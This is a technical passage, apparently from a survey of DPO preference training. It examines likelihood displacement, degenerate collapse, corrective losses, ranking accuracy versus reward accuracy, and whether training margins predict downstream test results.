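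The same thing can happen in safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, though both models already refused most of them. They sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt, labelled refusals as better than compliance, and used a reward model to break ties. For more than 70% of prompts both responses were refusals, so DPO mostly taught the model to prefer one refusal to another. The loss fell as intended, but the refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on test prompts.

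Razin and colleagues derived a score to identify pairs that are likely to cause displacement before training begins. Let H_c be the sum of the model's hidden states over the positions of the chosen response, and H_r the same sum for the rejected response. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

CHES = H_c · H_r − ‖H_c‖²

A higher CHES score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly. The derivation assumes that training can adjust each hidden state freely, and it replaces a set of coefficients, which are mostly positive in practice, with ones. The score still worked well. The researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of AI-rated responses, by CHES score and trained separate models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. Chosen responses lost more log-probability in groups with higher scores and gained log-probability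 in the lowest-scoring groups.

CHES partly measures length, because over 99% of the dot products between hidden states were positive for Llama-3-8B, so a longer rejected response raises the score. Razin and colleagues therefore used a length-normalized version to filter the refusal data. Training on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them, and keeping up to 15% had a similar effect. Refusal rates dropped again when more pairs were kept. Discarding at least 85% of a dataset is a serious drawback, though this one had unusually many near-identical pairs. For general instruction following, they think displacement may often be benign.

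### Why chosen responses lose probability

Edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one response into the other, predicts displacement poorly. When Razin and colleagues grouped pairs by edit distance instead of CHES, the chosen responses gained probability in almost every group. An early explanation, in *Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024), had linked the drop to pairs with a small edit distance, whose responses have nearly the same wording. Such pairs are easy to find. In one UltraFeedback example reproduced in *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the chosen and rejected answers are both "Female."

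Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, look at gradients instead. Let g_c and g_r be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. A small step of gradient descent on one pair changes them by approximately

change in log π(y_c|x) ≈ C( ‖g_c‖² − g_c · g_r )

change in log π(y_r|x) ≈ C( g_c · g_r − ‖g_r‖² )

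where C is the learning rate times β times the gradient weight. Subtracting the second line from the first gives C‖g_c − g_r‖², which is never negative, so a small enough step can't shrink the pair's margin. The individual changes depend on the dot product, an effect that Yuan and colleagues call gradient entanglement:

- If g_c · g_r is smaller than both squared lengths, the chosen response rises and the rejected one falls.
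- If it lies between a smaller ‖g_c‖² and a larger ‖g_r‖², both fall.
- If it lies between a smaller ‖g_r‖² and a larger ‖g_c‖², both rise.

For example, if the chosen response's gradient has a squared length of 4, the rejected response's has a squared length of 9, and their dot product is 5, the log-probabilities change by −C and −4C. The margin grows by 3C even though both responses become less likely. On a dataset of Reddit summaries, Yuan and colleagues saw both log-probabilities rise over training for Mistral 7B and both fall for Llama-3 8B. The rejected response often has the longer gradient, which helps explain why both log-probabilities so commonly fall together.

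CHES has the same form as the condition for the chosen response to fall, with summed hidden states in place of gradients, so the two can be understood as one explanation at two levels of detail. They also explain why Pal and colleagues' observation was partly right. In simplified models, Yuan and colleagues prove that the dot product of the two responses' gradients grows as the responses share more tokens. Shared wording matters through its effect on the gradients, and two differently worded refusals can affect them in the same way.

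None of this determines which other responses gain probability. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe a "squeezing effect", in which lowering a rejected token's probability moves probability toward tokens the model already favoured. This follows from the softmax, the function that converts logits into probabilities. A gradient step that lowers the rejected token's log-probability raises each other token's logit in proportion to its current probability. Suppose the probabilities are 70% for the model's favourite token, 25% for a second token and 5% for the rejected one. A step of size 1 changes the logits by +0.70, +0.25 and −0.95, and the probabilities become about 81%, 18% and 1%. The second token loses probability even though its logit rises. If it belongs to the chosen response, the other half of the DPO update raises its probability, but not necessarily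 by enough to offset the loss.

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, describe how these effects develop over training. They identify three properties: a drastic drop in the rejected response's likelihood, a degradation of learning into mere suppression of rejected responses, and a dispersion of probability to unseen responses. To explain these properties, they differentiate the loss with respect to the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. The gradient for the rejected response is larger than that for the chosen one by a factor of π(y_c|x)/π(y_r|x). As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, its gradient goes to infinity and the chosen response's gradient goes to zero.

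This argument is weaker than it looks because it depends on measuring change in raw probability. A very large derivative with respect to a tiny probability is not evidence that the parameter updates neglect the chosen response. The gradients with respect to the two log-probabilities have equal size, βσ(−m), and shrink together as the margin grows. Yan and colleagues themselves note that the gradients on individual token logits have a similar scale for both responses.

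In their toy experiment, which used a small network with four prompts and ten responses, the chosen responses gained probability at first and lost it later, while responses outside the dataset gained probability. A check early in training would have missed this fall. It was mildest when the model initially gave both the chosen and rejected responses a fairly high probability, as it does for text it generated.

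Experiments on mathematics problems support that last point for Baichuan2-13B but hardly for the 33B version. Before DPO, the 13B model earned full marks on 32% of the problems. This rose to 37% when both responses in each training pair came from the Baichuan2 family and fell to 27% when neither did. The 33B model scored 44.5% before DPO, 47.5% with the family's own responses and 46.6% with outside ones. The 13B model also trained on responses written by the 33B model, so its data were not entirely its own.

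### A shift that both responses share

*ECHO*, from October 2026, follows the shared movement inside the model and finds that it can destroy the model's ability to generate text while ranking keeps improving. Most of its experiments depart from standard DPO by scoring each response by its average log-probability per token, without a reference model, and training the model to rank several responses at once. The main dataset has 5,383 lists of four driving decisions, ordered by how severe their consequences would be.

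After 504 training steps, Llama-2-7B ranked the best response first in 99.5% of 600 unseen lists. But 96% of its samples had degenerated, almost all into repetitions of the fragment "textt". Li and colleagues measured how probability had shifted at each position of the rejected responses, and found that "textt" had gained 89% of the probability lost by the base model's predictions.

The researchers repeated the training on 17 base-model lineages with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and 14 collapsed within six times the original training budget. Twelve ended up repeating a single token, while Qwen2.5-14B cycled through forms of "collision" and Gemma-2-9B through forms of "crash". Llama-3.2-3B remained fluent even at six times the budget. Phi-3-mini and Gemma-2-2B also did not collapse, but the researchers trained them for only three times the budget. Updating all the parameters of Llama-2-7B,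 rather than small added matrices, led to the same collapse. The researchers had predicted in writing, based on two earlier full-parameter runs, that it would happen between steps 200 and 300, and it happened at step 250.

To find the cause, they subtracted the base model's final hidden state from the trained model's at every position and averaged the differences to get what they call the common-mode offset. The offset pointed in nearly the same direction across prompts and was similar for chosen and rejected responses, with cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.996. In four collapsing runs, adding only the offset to the base model lowered both responses' scores by 15 to 65 nats per token but changed the gap between them by only 0.2 to 2.7. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning also produced such an offset, but it was harmless and did not strongly favour any particular token.

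Four interventions show that the offset causes the collapse. Adding only the offset to the base model's hidden states made "textt" the top token at nearly every position of the rejected responses, while adding only the position-specific remainder rarely did. When the researchers removed the offset from the rejected side of the loss calculation during training, no token took over. Injecting the offset into an untrained copy during generation made the same token dominate on every held-out prompt, but injecting random vectors of equal length did not. Subtracting half of the offset's effect on the logits of a collapsed model reduced degenerate outputs from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts, and the chosen responses regained 8.7 nats per token of log-likelihood.

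Standard DPO was much milder. Li and colleagues attribute this to the loss's "demand", which they define as the margin per token at which the gradient weight has shrunk to about 1% of its starting value. For a per-token loss, the demand is roughly 5/β. Standard DPO sums over the response, so its demand is 5/β divided by the response length. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback, with wins judged by a public reward model.

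| Loss | Training budget | Demand (nats per token) | Lost probability taken by one token | Degenerate samples | Wins against the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking, β = 0.12 | 1× | 42 | 97% | 99% | 25% |
| SimPO, all parameters | 1× | 2.4 | 3% | 0.7% | 10% |
| SimPO, all parameters | 3× | 2.4 | 27% | 80% | 7% |
| Standard DPO, β = 0.1 | 1× | 0.3 | 4% | 3% | 68% |
| Standard DPO, β = 0.1 | 3× | 0.3 | 4% | 1% | 66% |

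Adding a reference model to the per-token loss still left 99% of samples degenerate, so the reference model is not what protects DPO. DPO's low demand is a more plausible explanation, but it isn't a hard limit. For an average response of 182 tokens, that demand corresponds to an unscaled margin of 50 nats, whereas margins in Xu and colleagues' DPO runs passed 1,000 nats at the same β. DPO's offset also tripled in length between the two budgets in the table. Longer training on a small dataset could therefore be riskier than these runs suggest.

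Across 17 runs on UltraFeedback, those with higher ranking accuracy on held-out pairs tended to produce worse responses. Accuracy had a correlation of −0.78 with win rate, the rate at which the reward model preferred a run's samples to the base model's. A second reward model gave −0.79. These correlations mostly compare runs trained with different losses. Only three runs used standard DPO, and their ranking accuracies (63–64%) and win rates (66–68%) span too narrow a range to show any trend. The results therefore don't establish that a DPO run with higher accuracy will write worse text than another DPO run.

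A comparison within one method is more convincing. Li and colleagues trained SimPO from its developers' fine-tuned checkpoint with the published settings. Tripling the training budget raised held-out ranking accuracy from 67% to 75% but lowered the win rate against the starting checkpoint from 63% to 34%. No single token dominated the output, but the text had drifted away from what the starting model would write.

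The size of the margin didn't reliably predict when the takeover would begin either. On the driving data, it began at a per-token policy margin of 13 to 27 nats for OLMo-3 and 44 to 59 nats for OLMo-2. Li and colleagues conclude that developers can't use a margin threshold to decide when to stop training.

### Losses that hold likelihood in place

To prevent displacement, a loss must depend on at least one response's absolute likelihood. Pal and colleagues' DPO-Positive subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen response falls below its reference likelihood. In the form that Yuan and colleagues tabulate, the loss is

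−log σ( m − λ · max(0, −ρ_c) )

where λ sets the penalty's strength. In the worked example from the first section, the chosen response had lost 5 nats and the margin was 3.0. With λ = 1, the quantity inside σ becomes −2, and the pair's gradient weight rises from 0.047 to 0.88. The pair therefore keeps a strong influence on training until the chosen response recovers.

A simpler option is to add a supervised term, −γ log π(y_c|x), to the DPO loss. This rewards the model for giving the chosen response a high probability, however large the margin already is. In the refusal experiments, the supervised term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering by CHES raised refusal rates further.

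Cal-DPO, also proposed in 2024, gives each response its own target by adding the squared penalties (ρ_c − 1/(2β))² and (ρ_r + 1/(2β))². At β = 0.1, these pull the chosen response toward a gain of 5 nats and the rejected one toward a loss of 5. The penalties therefore also work against any unscaled margin above 10 nats.

DPO-Shift weakens the push on the rejected response instead. Yang and colleagues multiply that response's implicit reward by a factor f between 0 and 1:

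−log σ( βρ_c − f · βρ_r )

An equal fall in both responses' log-likelihoods no longer cancels completely. If both fall by another 10 nats, the quantity inside σ drops by 10β(1 − f), which is 0.05 when β = 0.1 and f = 0.95. Yan and colleagues' Flex-DPO is the same idea in different notation, with separate values of β for the two responses.

Yang and colleagues prove that DPO-Shift involves a trade-off between the chosen log-probability and the reward margin. Compared with a DPO step, a DPO-Shift step changes the chosen log-probability by an extra amount proportional to (1 − f) g_c · g_r, which contains the same dot product as in gradient entanglement. It also changes a smoothed version of reward accuracy by an extra amount proportional to (1 − f)(g_c · g_r − ‖g_r‖²). For Llama 3-8B on UltraFeedback, the first quantity was positive for 71.4% of test pairs and the second was negative for 81.7%,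 so on most pairs DPO-Shift increases the chosen log-probability relative to DPO but reduces the margin.

A small shift made a large difference to likelihood. With f = 0.95, the model's perplexity on held-out chosen responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO, a difference of about 1.4 nats per token. Reward accuracy was almost unchanged. The effect on the quality of generated text was less clear. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4o graded answers out of 10, DPO scored 6.51, f = 0.95 scored 6.44 and f = 0.9 scored 6.74. At f = 0.5, the score fell to 6.12, and reward accuracy was also lower.

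N-DPO, the method that Im and colleagues propose, preserves the pair's combined probability. It scores responses per token and adds the penalty

λ ( log [ (p_c + p_r) / (p_c,ref + p_r,ref) ] )²

where p_c and p_r are the geometric means of the token probabilities in the chosen and rejected responses, and the subscript "ref" marks the reference model's values. In the three-response example, the penalty is zero for the first result and 1.06λ for the second, although their margins are identical. The table compares remedies on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The win rate comes from AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares answers with GPT-4's and corrects for length, and the benchmark column covers seven tests of knowledge and reasoning.

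| Method | Win rate | Change in benchmark average (points) | Reward accuracy, per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 18.8% | | |
| DPO | 21.7% | −3.3 | 74.7% |
| DPO with supervised term | 4.1% | +0.5 | 37.7% |
| DPO-Positive | 15.9% | +1.4 | 61.9% |
| N-DPO | 25.0% | +3.0 | 77.2% |

DPO-Positive and the supervised term protected benchmark scores but lost much of the preference learning. The supervised result probably also reflects poor settings, since training with the supervised term scored 93.5% on an older version of AlpacaEval in an appendix, compared with 76.4% in the main results.

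N-DPO's advantage over DPO also needs qualification, because N-DPO adds both length normalization and a penalty. Im and colleagues found that adding the penalty to length-normalized DPO gained between 0.7 and 1.9 percentage points across three models. Without the penalty, their length-normalized Llama model reached 28.5%, higher than N-DPO's 25.0% in the table. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from length normalization or tuning. Strengthening the penalty by raising λ from 0.025 to 0.1 lowered the average per-token margin by only 8% to 11% and changed reward accuracy by at most 1.3 points.

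The same paper shows that a few tokens account for much of the drop in likelihood. After DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the log-probability of most tokens had changed by less than 2.5 nats, but the token with the largest drop in a response had typically lost about 10. In a rough calculation from the paper's figures for two other models, 4.9% of tokens account for about 68% of the net fall in log-probability for Mistral-7B, and 1.8% account for a similar share for OLMo-7B. Line breaks, full stops and words such as "the" are prominent among these tokens. This helps explain how DPO can improve a model's answers while making the chosen responses far less likely, since a response can lose many nats from its formatting alone.

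N-DPO shrank these outliers for Llama and OLMo but not for Mistral, where their average loss rose from 4.1 to 6.0 nats. The average token also lost more under N-DPO than under DPO for both Mistral and OLMo. The selected N-DPO runs used learning rates about three times higher, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

To hold up likelihood under a more demanding ranking loss, Li and colleagues added one of three terms: a supervised term, DPO-Positive's penalty or N-DPO's penalty. They trained Llama-2-7B for three times as long as usual, and one token still took 71% to 81% of the lost probability. The supervised term kept visible damage low, with 2% of samples degenerate, compared with 18% for N-DPO's penalty and 24% for DPO-Positive's.

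Combining a direct penalty on the hidden-state offset with the supervised term prevented any token from taking over. It also cut the training margin from 67–87 nats per token to 30–37, while ranking accuracy changed by no more than about two points. Nearly all of the extra margin in the unprotected runs came from further lowering the likelihood of rejected responses.

### What to log beside the margin

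The simplest addition is to record ρ_c and ρ_r separately for every pair. Dividing the mean implicit rewards in TRL's logs by β gives the average changes in nats. These averages show whether displacement is occurring across the dataset, and a scatter plot of ρ_c against ρ_r shows which pairs are affected. The plot separates pairs whose chosen response became more likely from pairs whose margin comes entirely from the rejected response becoming less likely. The fall in rejected responses can account for most of the margin. In a study of financial filings, it accounted for over 96%. The same plot is useful for held-out pairs, where Yang and colleagues also found displacement.

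Dividing each change by the response's length makes long and short responses easier to compare. Recording the largest single-token drop in each chosen response helps distinguish a response with a few unlikely line breaks from one that has become less likely throughout. Computing length-normalized CHES scores before training can also identify the pairs most likely to cause displacement.

These measurements cover only responses in the dataset, so they don't show which other responses have become more likely. To find out, developers need to sample from the model during training and measure the samples' likelihood under the starting model. In the SimPO run whose win rate fell to 34%, the samples' average negative log-likelihood under the starting model rose from 1.35 nats per token at the smaller budget to 3.86 at the larger one. Checking for repeated phrases would have missed the problem, because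 none of the samples at the larger budget counted as degenerate.

Developers who can read hidden states can track the common-mode offset and the tokens it favours most. In seven of nine collapsing lineages, the token that eventually took over was among the offset's top eight beforehand, in one case 1,200 steps earlier. Li and colleagues found this by looking back at completed runs, so nobody has yet shown how often the signal would raise a false alarm. Fluent failures such as lost refusals need a separate check of the samples' content, because a model can comply with a harmful request in ordinary text.

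## Whether margins rank unseen responses correctly

Reward accuracy on held-out preference pairs measures how often the implicit reward ranks the preferred response higher. Ranking accuracy on the same pairs measures how often the model gives that response the higher probability. A model can do well on one and badly on the other, because its probabilities still reflect the reference model's preferences.

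### How the reference model offsets the ranking

Suppose the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response is c nats higher than for the chosen one. The policy's log-probability margin is then m/β − c, so the policy ranks the pair correctly only when the implicit reward margin m exceeds βc. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* states the same condition in terms of the loss, which has to fall to −log σ(βc). The table gives the thresholds for β = 0.1.

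| Reference model's lead for the rejected response (nats) | Margin needed (β-scaled) | Loss at that margin | Gradient weight at that margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

Suppose the reference model favors the rejected response by 50 nats and training gives the pair an implicit reward margin of 3. With β = 0.1, that margin is a shift of 30 nats toward the chosen response. The policy margin is then 30 − 50 = −20 nats, so the rejected response is still almost 500 million times more likely. By then the pair has lost most of its gradient weight, and it will lose nearly all of the rest before the ranking changes.

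Leads of this size are common. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a version of UltraFeedback, *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* reports that the reference model's gap between the two responses has a standard deviation of 47 nats.

A model can rank pairs wrongly even when training has succeeded. At 75% agreement and β = 0.1, the optimal margin is 11 nats, so a perfectly calibrated model would still misrank every pair where the reference model favored the rejected response by more than 11 nats.

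### How rarely training changed a ranking

The first systematic measurements date from 2024. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* found that most open models tuned with DPO or RLHF had ranking accuracies below 60% on common preference datasets. The researchers then calculated an idealized ranking accuracy, which is what each model would reach if training found the exact optimum of its objective. If a share α of raters prefers the chosen response, the optimal policy margin is

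(1/β) ln( α / (1 − α) ) − c

and the idealized accuracy is the share of pairs for which this is positive. The table compares it with measured accuracy on a dataset that records α. The idealized figures are medians over a range of β values.

| Model | Measured, per token | Idealized, per token | Measured, summed | Idealized, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 54% | 98% | 42% | 99% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 53% | 97% | 42% | 99% |
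| Gemma-7B-IT | 54% | 73% | 40% | 93% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 53% | 97% | 40% | 99% |

The gaps run from 19 to 59 percentage points, but they look worse than they are for two reasons. Chosen responses are usually longer, which lowers their summed log-probability and helps explain accuracies below 50%. The ideal is also very demanding, because the optimal margin is infinite when all raters agree. The researchers replaced α = 1 with a value slightly below it, but the optimal margin is still large. A model that reached this ideal would be badly overconfident, because each pair has only a few raters.

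A second experiment, which doesn't depend on the ideal, followed individual pairs through training. The researchers trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human judgements about assistant replies. They sorted 1,000 training pairs by whether the reference model and the model being trained each ranked them correctly. In the Pythia run, the loss fell steadily, but when validation loss was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that started out wrong. Most of the growth in margins came from pairs already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only much later, when the model was overfitting. The pairs that were hardest to correct were much longer than the easy ones.

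### Two corrections proposed in 2026

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call the problem "premature satisfaction", because a pair's gradient shrinks while its ranking is still wrong. A better reference model does not eliminate the problem. When they used a model already aligned with SimPO as the reference, it still favoured the rejected response in about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs.

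Their fix, HyPO, changes only those pairs. It replaces the reference model's gap with zero wherever the reference favours the rejected response, so the loss becomes

−log σ( β( Δ − max(0, Δ_ref) ) )

where Δ is the policy margin and Δ_ref is the same gap under the reference model. In a comparison with identical settings, ranking accuracy on held-out pairs was 60.4% with HyPO and 55.9% with DPO. An AI judge preferred HyPO's answers to DPO's 55.9% of the time.

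That run used β = 0.01, a setting where premature satisfaction should be mild. When the two responses in a pair with a 50-nat deficit become equally likely, the pair's gradient weight is still 0.38 under DPO, compared with 0.5 under HyPO. This may be why the gain was modest and why about 40% of held-out pairs remained in the wrong order. Yuan and colleagues also acknowledge that if the reference model disagrees with a label because the label is wrong, HyPO pushes harder than DPO toward the wrong answer.

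*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* shows that the optimum of the RLHF objective can itself favour the rejected response. This happens when the reference model's log-probability gap in favour of that response is larger than the reward difference divided by β. The researchers find this in 45.5% of pairs, but that figure is probably too high. The average reward difference divided by β was 0.20 nats, which at β = 0.1 is a reward difference of 0.02. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators would then split 50.5% to 49.5%, so the reward scores don't seem to be on a log-odds scale. If typical agreement were 75% and the reference gaps followed a bell curve, the share would be a little over a third, which is still large.

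Their method, CPO, subtracts an extra term from the margin inside the loss:

−log σ( m − γ( 1/π_ref(y_c|x) + 1/π_ref(y_r|x) ) )

The term raises the target margin when both responses are unlikely under the reference model. As printed, it can't work for ordinary responses, because a log-probability of −120 nats makes 1/π_ref about 10⁵², a target no model could reach. The experiments presumably used a rescaled probability, such as an average per token.

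To test the method with a poor reference model, the researchers fine-tuned the reference model on rejected responses from part of the dataset. They then ran DPO and CPO from that model on the remaining pairs and measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for response length.

| Share of data used to spoil the reference | Pairs where it favours the rejected response | DPO win rate | CPO win rate |
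|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 53.2% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.9% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.1% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

During these runs, the researchers also tracked the share of pairs with a positive margin but a negative policy margin. This share rose early under both methods and then fell quickly under CPO, while many pairs kept this combination of margins under DPO.

The same study tested HyPO's basic idea, clipping the reference gap at zero, and measured a win rate of 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for CPO. That comparison did not include standard DPO, so it doesn't contradict the finding that clipping improves on DPO.

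How much ranking accuracy matters is disputed. The argument for it is that a deployed model generates text from its own probabilities, without the reference model. But where the RLHF optimum keeps the reference model's order, the KL penalty is working as designed. The model is also unlikely to generate either response word for word. A response at −120 nats has a probability of about 10⁻⁵², and the order of two probabilities that small is weak evidence about typical output. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* itself does not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, and in *ECHO*'s comparison across losses, ranking accuracy was negatively correlated with win rate.

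### Whether implicit rewards carry over to new pairs

Subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities removes the offset, so reward accuracy is the fairer test of what DPO has learned. The natural comparison is an explicit reward model. It starts from the same language model and trains on the same pairs with the same kind of loss, but an added output layer produces its score.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained implicit and explicit reward models on three preference datasets, using Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the two were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of runs. On five other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in over 90% of runs, and the implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

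In separate tests, the explicit reward model did better than the implicit one both when the prompts changed from Reddit posts to news articles and when the prompts stayed the same but a different model wrote the responses. The difference also affected later training. When the two reward models labelled fresh samples for further rounds of DPO, Gemma-2B reached a win rate of 13.9% with explicit labels and 11.1% with implicit ones.

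Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, report the same advantage on text that the models generated themselves. They relabelled HH-RLHF with a reward model that served as the ground truth, and found that the explicit model's preference probabilities were closer to the true ones than the implicit model's. This comparison may understate the implicit model's accuracy, because their formula for its probabilities omits β, which would make it look overconfident if they trained with β below 1. The omission does not affect which response ranks higher.

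The implicit reward of Tulu-3-8B-DPO ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly on *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences, compared with 70.0% for an explicit reward model of similar size. The models had different training data, so the gap can't be attributed to the type of reward alone.

### Why wording matters so much

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the weakness to reliance on particular tokens. In their simplest experiment, prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four chosen responses that agreed and four rejected responses that disagreed. After training, the implicit reward ranked these responses perfectly, even on new prompts. When they paraphrased the responses, its accuracy fell to about 2%, while the explicit reward model's accuracy stayed at 100%.

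An accuracy of 2% is much worse than guessing, so the implicit reward had systematically reversed the paraphrases. The mathematics of a single training step suggests why. If the hidden states stay fixed, an explicit reward for a new response changes in proportion to

h · (h_c − h_r)

where the three vectors are the hidden states of the new, chosen and rejected responses. Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar hidden states, so their rewards move together. For an implicit reward, each pair of token positions also has a coefficient that depends on the tokens themselves. Suppose that in two similar contexts the model gives "Yes" and "Sure" 50% each. The coefficient is then +0.5 if the new response has the same token as the chosen one and −0.5 if it has the other. Raising "Yes" lowers "Sure", because the two words compete for the same probability. Lowering a rejected word likewise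 raises its synonyms.

The researchers then tested six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on real datasets.

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | held out from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
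| RewardMATH (mathematics) | held out from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Compared with the explicit reward, the implicit reward did worst when the subject stayed the same and the wording changed. It did better than the explicit reward on mathematics and code after training on chat, though Razin and colleagues don't explain why. So Lin and colleagues' finding that explicit models nearly always do better on other datasets doesn't hold for every kind of shift. Their datasets covered chat, question answering and summaries, but not mathematics or code.

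*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* offers the rival explanation that DPO has to learn to generate good answers, which is harder than telling good answers from bad ones. Razin and colleagues tested this idea with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward was higher for the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, a slightly better result than the explicit model's, even though the same language model could not generate a single correct route. A model can therefore learn to rank answers without learning to generate them.

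This test does not rule out the rival paper's other argument, that the cause is inefficient learning over a large vocabulary with many rare tokens. The paper proposes removing the softmax from the implicit reward. This would also remove the competition between "Yes" and "Sure", so the two explanations partly overlap on the cause.

### Comparing training margins with held-out margins

The usual check for overfitting is to compare the distribution of margins on training pairs with the distribution on held-out pairs. The two should look alike if the model has learned what preferred responses have in common, but the training margins will be larger if it has memorized individual labels. In the extreme case of random labels, which a model can fit only by memorizing, training margins could grow large while held-out margins were negative about as often as positive.

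Logged training margins can hide this gap. Training software computes a pair's margin just before the model learns from that pair, so the margins logged during the first pass over the data are effectively margins on unseen pairs. A one-pass run can therefore show almost no gap, however much the model has memorized. A fair comparison requires recomputing the margins for both sets with the same checkpoint.

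The mean margin is also a poor statistic for the comparison. In this made-up example, the model ranks 75% of held-out pairs correctly at both checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Margin on correctly ranked pairs | Margin on misranked pairs | Mean margin | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | +1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| Later | +5 | −5 | 2.5 | 1.26 |

The mean held-out margin has grown fivefold, but the model ranks no more pairs correctly, and its held-out loss is now well above the 0.69 it had before training. A rising held-out loss with steady reward accuracy is a sign of overconfidence. If held-out reward accuracy is far below training accuracy, the model has fitted the training labels in a way that doesn't carry over to unseen pairs. Neither pattern shows which labels were wrong.

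The absence of a gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because held-out pairs normally come from the same source as the training pairs. In the agreement experiment, accuracy on new prompts would have been perfect, even though it was 2% on paraphrases. The model trained on RewardMATH would also have passed, at 97%, but its accuracy was no better than chance on another set of mathematics problems. If annotators consistently favoured longer answers, the held-out labels would share that bias, and a model that had learned it would score well.

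*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows with a small example that the mix of pairs matters as well. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the model has only one adjustable parameter, so it cannot order all three correctly. When 50 of the 60 comparisons were between the first and third responses, DPO ranked those two correctly but put the second response, the best one, last. That model would still rank most held-out pairs correctly if they came in the same proportions. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO put the best response first.

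Held-out pairs also don't measure what the model will write. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* reports that Pythia 2.8B's win rate started to fall during training while its loss on test pairs was still improving. A stricter check, like Lin and colleagues' second test, would collect new responses to held-out prompts and have a judge label them. If those responses come from the model being trained, the check covers the text it now produces.

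## Margins compared with downstream test results

A model can rank unseen preference pairs correctly and still get worse at the tasks its developers want it to do. Margins are a useful guide to training only if they correlate with performance on separate tests, such as benchmarks or real tasks.

By 2024, researchers had seen that model quality can fall as preference training continues. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues trained models with DPO, IPO and a similar method. As the models moved away from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell, often before the end of the first epoch. The term "overoptimization" comes from RLHF, where optimizing too hard against a reward model lowers the quality that its scores are supposed to measure.

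Margins usually grow over the same period, but so do the number of updates and the distance from the reference model. A decline in test results late in a run therefore doesn't show that large margins cause it. A practitioner choosing among finished runs also can't infer from the decline whether those with larger margins perform worse.

### One margin, three test results

Yuan's study of financial filings, *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, tracks margins and test results through training. Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B on 549 preference pairs with eight random seeds. The loss included a supervised term on the chosen responses, with a weight of 0.5. Yuan fixed the tests and success criteria before running six of the eight seeds, though only Yuan's own records support that timing.

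Each trained model answered 160 questions on each of three tasks. In the extraction task, the model had to find a company's ticker symbol, a section number and a date in a passage. In the JSON task, it had to write a structured command that calls the right software tool, and in the routing task, it had to assign one of five fixed labels to a user's query. Under the plan, a task counted as preserved only if the 90% confidence intervals for its change in accuracy lay within ±5 points.

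| Task | Accuracy before DPO | Accuracy after DPO | Change (points) | 90% interval across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.5 | −2.1 to +1.0 |
| JSON | 98.8% | 95.2% | −3.5 | −4.6 to −2.5 |
| Routing | 93.8% | 63.6% | −30.2 | −35.7 to −24.7 |

Extraction passed. The JSON task narrowly failed because a second interval, which allowed for variation between test questions, reached −5.3.

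The loss in routing did not show up in the margins. At the end of training, the mean margin (β-scaled and per token, with β = 0.5) was nearly the same on training pairs (7.12) as on 98 held-out pairs (6.98). The same models produced all three test results, so a single average over the preference pairs could not have predicted which task would get worse.

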